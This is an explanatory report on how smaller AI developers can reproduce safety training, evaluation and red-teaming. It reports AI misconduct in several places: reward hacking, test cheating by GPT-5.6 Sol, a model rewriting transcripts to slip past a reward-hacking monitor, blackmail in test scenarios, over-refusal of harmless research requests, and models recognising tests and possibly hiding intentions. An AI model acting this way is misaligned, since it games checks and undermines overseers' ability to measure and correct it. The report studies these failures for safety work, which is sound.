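| Parameters | Reward model's accuracy on human preferences | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 63% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 67% | 73% |
| 6.9 billion | 69% | 77% |

By accuracy, the usual measure, the smallest reward model was only slightly worse than the others, but it agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs then went badly wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, a penalty of 2.5 and 4.25 points at a β of 0.05, but their reward model scores rose by more than that. They therefore scored highest on the training objective among runs of their size, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time, and one of the models ran its words together without spaces.

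Anyone who read a few of those summaries would have known that something was wrong, but it takes expertise to know why it happened and what to change. Huang and colleagues already had that expertise. The lead author had published a list of 37 implementation details of PPO two years earlier. They also had computers supplied by Hugging Face, and they studied summarising, which is much easier to check than safety. Still, they wrote down a good deal of knowledge that had been tacit, and anyone can now download their code and start from a working system.

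### Open recipes since 2024

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to continue text, including safety training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) was the most complete public recipe for it in 2024. The team worked mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and named seven core contributors, including Shengyi Huang, the lead author of the RLHF reproduction. The team started from Llama 3.1, a free model from Meta, and released its training data, code, tests and finished models. It also reported what had not worked, which researchers often leave out.

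Tülu 3 replaced much of the RLHF pipeline with simpler methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. DPO needs less memory than PPO and is available in free software libraries, so it is much closer to ready to use. However, in Huang and colleagues' tests, DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which summary people preferred.

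Lambert and colleagues averaged the results of six safety tests, on which a higher score is better:

| Model | Developer | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Allen Institute for AI | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | Meta | 75.2 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | Allen Institute for AI | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion | Meta | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | OpenAI | 84.9 |
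| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | Anthropic | 91.8 |

Tülu 3's open recipe did better than Meta's post-training of the same base models at both smaller sizes, and came close to the cheaper closed models of the time. At 405 billion parameters, Tülu 3 scored 86.7, about the same as Meta's version, while the closed GPT-4o scored 90.9. So a fairly small expert team could match much of what leading labs did on these tests.

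These scores probably overstate Tülu 3's safety. The team set aside tests for each of the other skills and did not look at them until the end, but it did not do this for safety, so it could have unintentionally fitted its choices to the safety tests. A single average also does not show how often a model refuses harmless requests, so it does not allow a fair comparison of over-refusal between Tülu 3 and the closed models.

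The institute later applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a model it had trained from scratch in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which shows that the recipe was not tied to Llama. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same safety tests during development and added four new ones. It has 67 authors, according to the bibliography of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training. That number includes people who worked on the base model. The 67 include all seven core contributors to Tülu 3 and Michael Noukhovitch, who worked on the 2024 reproduction of RLHF.

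These reuses succeeded, but they are weak evidence that publication alone was enough, because the institute provided people as well as papers. Collins found the same in the laboratories that built TEA lasers. Outsiders may well have used the recipe just as successfully without publishing a paper about it.

#### Following the recipe to the end

Even with a complete recipe, a developer has to check the model during training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each training stage the institute had released. They gave it harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another AI model judge the answers. Of Olmo 3's two branches, Instruct answers directly and Think writes out its reasoning first.

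| Share of answers judged unsafe | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

Post-training made both branches much safer than the base model. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, but the DPO stage that followed made both branches less safe. Reinforcement learning then recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as it had after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the base and final models would see a large improvement but would not know that the model had been safer partway through post-training.

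The later stages presumably improved the model in other ways, so stopping early might not have been better. The study also based these figures on one answer per request and a single AI judge. Still, the institute's experts designed the recipe themselves, and a small team following it would end up with the same weakness, possibly without knowing.

Teams that build on an existing model can easily make it less safe. Qwen3, a free family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a switch that makes the model reason before it answers, without changing the model itself. Latif and colleagues found that turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested. The worst increase was from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent, while the largest model's was less than two points. They also cite earlier work in which tuning a model on new data weakened its refusals even though nobody intended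 harm. A bank that tunes a free model to answer its customers can't assume that the original developer's safety training still works.

Repairing the damage may take fairly little data and hardware. Latif and colleagues restored much of the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 training prompts. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. This needs no more graphics memory than running the model. The repaired model kept most of its ability in mathematics. However, they repaired only one model, and used the same AI judge for training and for the final test, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well with that particular judge.

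### Balancing refusal and over-refusal

Published code can run the training, but the developer has to choose the training examples. Latif and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, in which adding safety examples made models safer but also made them refuse too many harmless requests. A team that wants a safer model will naturally add more refusals, so it could run into the same problem.

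Even a low rate of over-refusal can block many harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it refuses 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the chatbot is for and how much damage the harmful answers could do. A paper can report both rates for its own model, but a smaller developer still has to choose the right balance for its own customers.

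Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a recent model that had started to refuse harmless requests about AI safety research. Staff looked for the cause and found that some of the safety data was unbalanced, which had led the model to associate certain features of writing style with harmful requests. They tested this and found that the style itself changed how often the model refused. They then corrected the balance without using any data about AI safety research. A novice would probably have added examples of the refused requests with helpful answers instead.

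The difference matters because adding examples might have fixed that one topic and left the model refusing other harmless requests written in the same style. Anthropic also uses separate data to fix a problem and to test the fix, and keeps both separate from the monitoring that found the problem. A small developer could copy this, since it mostly takes discipline, but finding the cause of a problem takes experience, many test runs, or both. Anthropic needed several months for one subtler problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios.

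Leading labs still do not always get the balance right. For its later Mythos 5 model, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" but some worse answers when users discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions its chat service gives the model, and planned to fix the training later. These are Anthropic's own tests, so they do not show how Mythos 5 compares with an open model such as Olmo 3.

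### Noticing that a model is exploiting its reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning for more than summaries. They often reward a model for completing tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. This avoids some of the problems with imitating human taste, but a model can still learn to pass the tests without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

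Anthropic tested part of its system for detecting reward hacking on a set of realistic examples, and it caught about 90 per cent of them. In some of the examples it missed, a model did only the part of the task that counted towards the score, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote examples that the system normally caught, with feedback after each round, and about 40 per cent of them then fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. A smaller lab could build a simpler version, because a general-purpose AI model can read the transcripts. The lab would still have to think of running one and judge which alarms mattered.

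The stability tricks of 2023 may also have side effects in newer models. In a small follow-up experiment, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to exploit flaws in a programming task. The model's written reasoning accurately described its behaviour in the run without a divergence penalty, but not in the run with one. With only two runs, the result may not hold more widely. If it does, a developer who follows the standard advice to keep the penalty could make cheating harder to detect, and a textbook on RLHF written before reasoning models would not have warned them.

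### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, which gives developers a way to catch misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that an AI model could spot another model's reward hacking far better when it read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and output. The monitoring model could even be the weaker of the two.

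Checking a model's reasoning for cheating depends on the model having no reason to hide it there. If a grader sees the reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model mentions cheating, training may teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore aims to keep graders and the software that calculates rewards from seeing the reasoning. This rule is short and available to any developer.

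In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward software see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small number of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way the models reason.

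Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, guessed that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that looking at 100 random examples of what the graders received would have taken a few hours and probably caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, because if 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would miss a fault in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, like the earlier one, about 99 per cent of the time.

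OpenAI had the same trouble. Redwood Research had praised it for apparently keeping graders away from the reasoning, but OpenAI later built an automatic scan of past training that found some graders had seen it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that this probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed roughly constant. The reviewer still put the chance that training had taught the models to leave out signs of worrying goals at around 3 per cent.

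The accidents suggest that having experts is not enough. A smaller lab might even find the rule easier to follow, because it has fewer teams and fewer kinds of training task to check. Redwood's suggested tests are also easy to explain to other developers. One is to change the reasoning in an episode, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. A competent programmer could run this test without knowing much about AI safety.

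The harder part for a smaller developer is knowing that there is a rule against grading a model's reasoning, and when it applies. In Latif and colleagues' method for restoring safety, the grader deliberately reads the reasoning, which accounts for a quarter of the reward on harmful requests. They had a good reason, since users of a free model can see its reasoning, and it may contain dangerous instructions even when the answer is a refusal. A developer who wants to use the reasoning to detect cheating has a good reason not to grade it. Both pieces of advice are public, and the choice depends on who will see the reasoning and what the developer needs it for.

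### Safety research that labs keep to themselves

Smaller developers lack some knowledge that the leading labs could publish but don't, which Collins would call concealed knowledge. Lambert and colleagues noted that, in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, came with its post-training data. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omits several passages to protect the company's intellectual property, including some about how it checks training tasks. In the OpenAI case, Redwood's reviewer wrote that the most important missing fact was how much reinforcement learning the company does, which is commercially sensitive.

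Secrets about training data and scale concern capabilities as much as safety. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a participant in the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that labs may also hold back safety research for commercial gain. A lab could want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its competitors if governments tighten the rules. It might withhold a safety technique that it finds too expensive to use, since people would ask why it wasn't using it. Publishing a problem without a solution can also make a lab look bad.

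The evidence on how much safety research AI companies publish is mostly testimony. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its work on such risks, but that his own experience might not be typical. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. According to one essay, two Anthropic researchers said that staff are largely free to publish but have to weigh the time it takes.

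This makes it fairly clear that labs withhold some safety research, but much less clear why. The author acknowledges this and thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and many improvements seem too small or too much like routine engineering to be worth a paper. Huang and colleagues had to reconstruct details of just this kind. Labs also have good reasons to keep some findings private, such as a working way to bypass the safeguards on a model people already use.

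A former OpenAI employee told the author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would help labs whose staff live near each other and meet socially. A smaller lab in another country would miss out on this even if it read every paper. The author also suggests that secrecy may have a benefit, because each lab has to build its own safety team and so understands the methods better. That agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's view that firms learn to use outside research by doing their own. But it only helps developers that can afford such a team, and a five-person company tuning a free model would go without the method.

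## Can a smaller developer run a dangerous-capability test and read the result correctly?

People can sometimes get past a model's safety training, so a developer also needs to know what the model is capable of. Free software now lets a competent programmer run a published test of hacking skill without writing much code. But a low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and even specialists sometimes can't tell whether that happened. Most of the evidence comes from leading labs, specialist testers and academic papers, so it reflects the work of fairly skilled people. Less experienced teams probably do no better.

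### From a threat to a decision

Suppose a smaller lab has trained a general model and wants to know whether it could help a criminal break into computer systems. The work has seven steps, and software covers some of them much better than others:

| Step | What free software supplies | What the team has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick the threat | Nothing | Who might do harm, and what the model would add |
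| 2. Pick tasks | Ready-made sets of tasks | Whether the tasks resemble the threat |
| 3. Build the tools around the model | A basic agent and an isolated computer for it to work on | Which extra tools a real attacker would use |
| 4. Elicit | Repeated attempts and adjustable limits | Whether the model failed or the set-up did |
| 5. Score | Automatic checking and error margins | Whether the successes and failures are genuine |
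| 6. Compare with a threshold | Nothing | Which score would be too dangerous |
| 7. Decide | Nothing | Whether to release, add safeguards or test again |

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a free program called Inspect that handles much of steps 2 to 5. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks with correct answers, a solver and a scorer. The solver gives each task to the model, then runs the model's commands and returns the results until the model answers or reaches a limit. The scorer compares the model's answer with the correct one. Inspect can run the commands in an isolated environment, and it keeps a transcript of every attempt.

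Inspect's companion collection offers ready-made versions of public tests, including Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from past hacking competitions. In each task the model has to find a hidden string of text that proves it broke in, so the answer is easy to check. A team that can install Inspect can get a Cybench score for its model, probably within days.

That score shows only how well a model solves Cybench's competition tasks. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, says that before choosing a test, an evaluator may want to ask whether a model increases a malicious user's chance of success and whether the user's own expertise matters. A model that solves easy competition tasks might help a novice a lot but a professional very little. Competitions also leave out parts of a real attack, such as choosing a victim and avoiding detection. A team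 without a security specialist may pick Cybench because it is available, much as the users of fairness toolkits switched to classification because the example code used it.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 checklist, collected the best practices known at the time. It told labs to test for all the major risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action, and recommended free task sets such as Cybench. But its author had not worked out which evaluations were good, and thought that knowing this, along with the hard-to-explain parts of elicitation, might matter more than anything on the list. The checklist therefore left out some of what a newcomer would most need.

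The author also ranked developers by their practices. Google DeepMind came first, followed by OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta far behind them and everyone else behind Meta. The ranking is one person's judgment from 2024, but Meta's place suggests that size and wealth do not guarantee good testing.

#### Setting the threshold

Leading labs find it hard to set thresholds too. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026, it decided the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological threats. Experts had used the model in research exercises, and graders scored none of their reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

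In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that outsiders could not tell how high the numbers would have had to go to change it. He called such assessments "a function of vibes". A smaller lab could avoid part of this problem by writing down its threshold before it runs the test, which costs nothing. It would still need someone who knows enough about attacks to justify a threshold of 25 per cent rather than 10 or 50.

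A developer whose model is clearly weak can sometimes avoid the hard parts of testing. The 2024 checklist accepted easy tests and weak elicitation as long as the developer would be running the full evaluation by the time a model became dangerous. A smaller lab can also compare its model with a stronger one that skilled testers have already examined. If they found the stronger model well below a threshold, the weaker one is probably below it too. The comparison is unsafe if the smaller lab trained its model specifically on hacking, or if the stronger model scored low because it refused tasks.

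#### Downstream teams

Downstream teams usually need dangerous-capability tests less, because the original developer may have run them. They need to know whether a system will work properly in their particular setting, and ready-made tests are often poor at showing this. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation staff and so depend on tools that rarely address the questions they care about most, but the paper does not measure this.

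Holmes and colleagues give the example of a rail operator that wants an AI system to rank job applicants. The operator needs to know things that a general benchmark will not reveal, such as whether its recruiters will stop thinking for themselves once they see a ranked list. Holmes and colleagues suggest interviewing the staff and turning their worries into something measurable. The staff have an advantage here over an outside AI expert because they know how recruitment works there, including the shortcuts that nobody has written down.

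### How elicitation changes a score

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester gets from a model and the score a more skilled tester would get from the same model. A team cannot calculate its own gap because it would need the more skilled tester's score.

Testers try to close the gap by giving the model better tools and more time, turning on its reasoning, rewriting unclear instructions, or using a version without safety training so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They also let it try more than once. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a single attempt will usually fail, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

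The software around the model, known as scaffolding, determines which tools the model has and what it sees after each step, and it can make a large difference to test results. The 2024 checklist suggested that a lab using its own scaffolding should show that the scaffolding does at least as well as a public baseline. OpenAI, for example, had reported how its o1 model did on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, with a public scaffold called Agentless.

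A smaller lab can check its test set-up by running a well-known public model through it and comparing the result with the published score. If others got 40 per cent and the lab gets 22, something is wrong with the set-up. Matching the published score is only partly reassuring, since the lab's own model may need different tools or instructions, and the published score may be too low.

#### Measurements of the gap

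*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises earlier work on how elicitation affects test results. METR, a non-profit that tests leading labs' models, showed in 2024 that on some tasks where a model acts on its own, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. Apollo Research, another testing group, observed that models which fail a test without tools or scaffolding often pass with better elicitation. The UK institute treats any one benchmark result as a snapshot and looks at the trend across models and elicitation methods. METR's finding means that how a smaller lab runs a test could matter more than which version of its model it tests. But METR's tasks were of one kind, and models that work well with simple tools may be less sensitive to elicitation.

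Gringras and Salahshoor looked at whether the same problem affects academic papers. They searched a database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned large language models and found 112,303. An automatic filter left 18,574 that tested such models. They then compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the paper's researchers ran the test. For this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

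The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That gap grew by about 4 points a year. Even so, the conclusions in an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that AI can't do something when only an old or cheap model had failed.

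The 10.45 figure is probably too high. Most papers did not give the date of the test, so the researchers had to estimate it. If their estimates were too late, those papers would look further behind than they were. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, though their authors may have been more careful than most.

Much of this gap comes from researchers choosing old or cheap models, so it would not affect a developer testing its own newest model. Researchers' failure to report how they ran their tests is more relevant. Only 21.2 per cent of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. A newcomer who copies the method of a paper that omits this may test a model with its reasoning off and not realise that the setting matters.

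Small losses in elicitation multiply. If a set-up falls short in nine ways and each one cuts the model's performance by 10 per cent, only 39 per cent of it remains. Gringras and Salahshoor give this as an illustration, and note that it assumes the losses are independent, whereas in practice a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many papers would have reached a different conclusion with better elicitation.

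A proposed 13-item reporting checklist is meant to show readers which model, settings and tools produced a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand and trust a result. Better reporting would help smaller developers because they could copy the set-up that produced a high score.

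### A test that gives the wrong answer

A careful team can still go wrong, as this invented example shows. The team gives its model 60 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. It has decided that a model scoring 25 per cent or more would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The model solves 6 tasks, or 10 per cent.

The team knows that 60 tasks is a small sample, so it calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval with a standard formula, Wilson's:

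interval = [ p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

- p is the share of tasks solved, here 0.1.
- n is the number of tasks, here 60.
- z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

The result is an interval of about 5 to 20 per cent. Even the top of the interval is below 25 per cent, so the team concludes that the model is safe.

A more experienced tester then reads the transcripts of the 54 failures, fixes what she can, and runs those tasks again:

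| Reason for failure | Tasks | Solved after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The test cut off the model's commands after 60 seconds | 9 | 6 |
| The model reached the limit on the number of steps | 8 | 4 |
| The model refused | 5 | 2 |
| The model tried the wrong approach | 32 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 12 |

The model has now solved 18 tasks out of 60, or 30 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The first team calculated the interval correctly, but the formula uses only the score and the number of tasks. The interval therefore accounts only for chance in which 60 tasks the team chose, not for time limits, refusals or missing tools. With 60 successes in 600 tasks, the interval would have narrowed to about 8 to 13 per cent, making the team more confident in the wrong answer.

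The new score's interval runs from about 20 to 43 per cent, so the true figure could be on either side of the 25 per cent threshold. A cautious team would hold the model back until the whole interval was below the threshold. A team that wanted to release it could argue that the lower end of the interval is already below the threshold. The two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same data, so the team needs to choose one before it sees the score.

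The experienced tester also made a mistake by rereading only the failures, so her corrections could only raise the score. If 4 of the 18 successes came from finding the answer in a file left on the test computer, the score falls to 14 out of 60, or 23 per cent.

A team with no specialist could have found some of these problems by reading transcripts for a day or two. It takes little training to notice a refusal or a command that stopped after exactly 60 seconds. The 32 wrong approaches are harder to judge, because a novice would see only failed attacks where a security expert might see that some would have worked with one more tool.

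Experienced developers also rely on reading transcripts. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes how Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra tested a newer model on data analysis and found that it beat the previous one by nine points. He planned to share the result with Anthropic's researchers but read the transcripts first. They showed that the newer model tended to add a command limiting how many rows its database queries returned, which cast doubt on the apparent improvement.

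Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one of her examples, a laboratory test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein. A paper might claim that the treatment stopped the cells from making the protein, but the cells could instead be breaking it down faster. Similarly, a score of 6 out of 60 supports the claim that the model solved 6 tasks with those tools, limits and instructions, but the claim that it can't do more needs separate evidence.

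### When specialists cannot read the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, before its release. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave the testers the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, access to the model's reasoning, and a setup guide for its software. Few outside testers get this much, but a smaller lab has most of it for its own model.

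GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task it hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

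| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have taken a shortcut just because one was available. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

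Whether to count cheating as success also depends on the threat being tested. If a model breaks into the grading system during a test of whether it can do AI research, that should not count as research. In a hacking test, the same break-in might be the most worrying result. A team whose automatic scorer checks only the final answer would count the cheating as success by default, and might never realize it had made a choice.

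METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement was too uncertain, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI. This was sensible, but it required knowing what other models can do and how quickly they improve. A smaller developer with only its own score would have had much less to go on.

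#### Problems with the tasks

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of hard tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours or more. One or two results on those five can greatly change the time horizon measured for a strong model. Most smaller developers have weaker models, so they will not have this problem yet, but they may well have the related problem of faulty tasks.

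OpenAI audited widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and found flawed tasks in them. A model looks weaker than it is if the checking program rejects correct answers, and stronger if the answer is visible somewhere. Suppose 10 of the 60 tasks in the invented example were impossible to pass. The 18 successes would then be out of 50, or 36 per cent instead of 30. Smaller developers who download a popular benchmark also get its flaws, but they can read the audits for free.

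In November 2026 METR extended its test with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In one new task, AI models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were much better at coding. So choosing what to test, which Inspect also leaves to people, seems to be one of the harder parts to automate.

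Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts about AI replacing researchers, but it is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can give the model a tidy part of the job, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, and do the messy parts themselves.

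#### Models that recognise a test

Better scaffolding will not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately performs badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing this. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model made METR more confident in its result. A smaller lab can also review its own model's reasoning, but this check is much less useful if training has taught the model to hide its intentions, which is a risk when graders see the reasoning during training.

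Signs that a model recognizes a test can be hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed just as often and not mentioned it.

Most research on this problem concerns how a model behaves rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. OpenAI expected them to behave better in tests than in real use, but they respected warnings more often in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the scores themselves were inaccurate. A smaller developer could similarly use its own tests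 to check whether a new version is worse than the last, without relying much on the exact score.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user cheema, notes that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and act on that belief, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If so, even readers of Anthropic's audits cannot adjust the results for it. A smaller lab without tools for examining a model's internal workings would also lack a figure for how often its own model did this.

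### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's own experience. It argues that a safety claim is only as good as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build. It covers tests of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm, not tests of what the model is capable of, but some of its advice applies to both.

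One of the main arguments in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* is that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. Kumari gives Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail someone who needs sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring over-refusal as well as harmful answers. A novice team could easily get this wrong, because refusals are much easier to count than good answers.

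Anthropic also warns against testing with single questions, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. In one of its examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. Even without gradual pressure, single questions understate the risk, because a model that gives a bad answer 2 per cent of the time has about an 18 per cent chance of giving at least one in ten independent turns.

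Many developers use AI models as judges, because people can't read thousands of conversations. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that these judges can miss harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own company. A judge might pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Small teams have the most to gain from automatic judging but the fewest people to check it, so they are at particular risk.

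Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores can also depend on minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the answers. Anthropic's three priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI judges against human experts, and report uncertainty. A small team can define what it wants to measure and report uncertainty without much experience. To check an AI judge, it could have people grade a few hundred answers and see how often the judge agrees with them, but in a field like biology those people would have to be biologists.

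The advice on choosing experts is harder for smaller developers to follow. Anthropic recommends that specialists in measurement work with specialists in the subject, such as psychologists for conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard for the outside evaluators who test its models. The first requirement is expertise in assessing models, including the ways evaluations can go wrong. Anthropic can afford both kinds of specialist, but a five-person team might have neither.

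Running the tests can also be dangerous. Testers sometimes turn off a model's safeguards to see how it behaves, and the model may then probe systems outside the test. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. A smaller lab that runs hacking tasks needs to take the same care. Inspect's sealed-off environments help, but someone still has to set them up correctly and check that the model can't get out.

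## How much does red-teaming depend on who does it?

Red-teaming results depend heavily on what the red-teamers think to try, because they make up their attacks as they go. Free tools and collections of past attacks let a small team find many common failures. They help much less with deciding what to look for, judging specialised harms, or finding failures that affect only some languages or users. The evidence comes mainly from large companies and academic researchers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well smaller labs or downstream teams would red-team.

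### The five stages

In a red-team exercise, a developer defines the threat, recruits testers, has them probe the system, judges how serious the failures are, and fixes them. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 exercises. It is the team's account of its own work, so it is a better guide to how experienced testers operate than to how much they miss.

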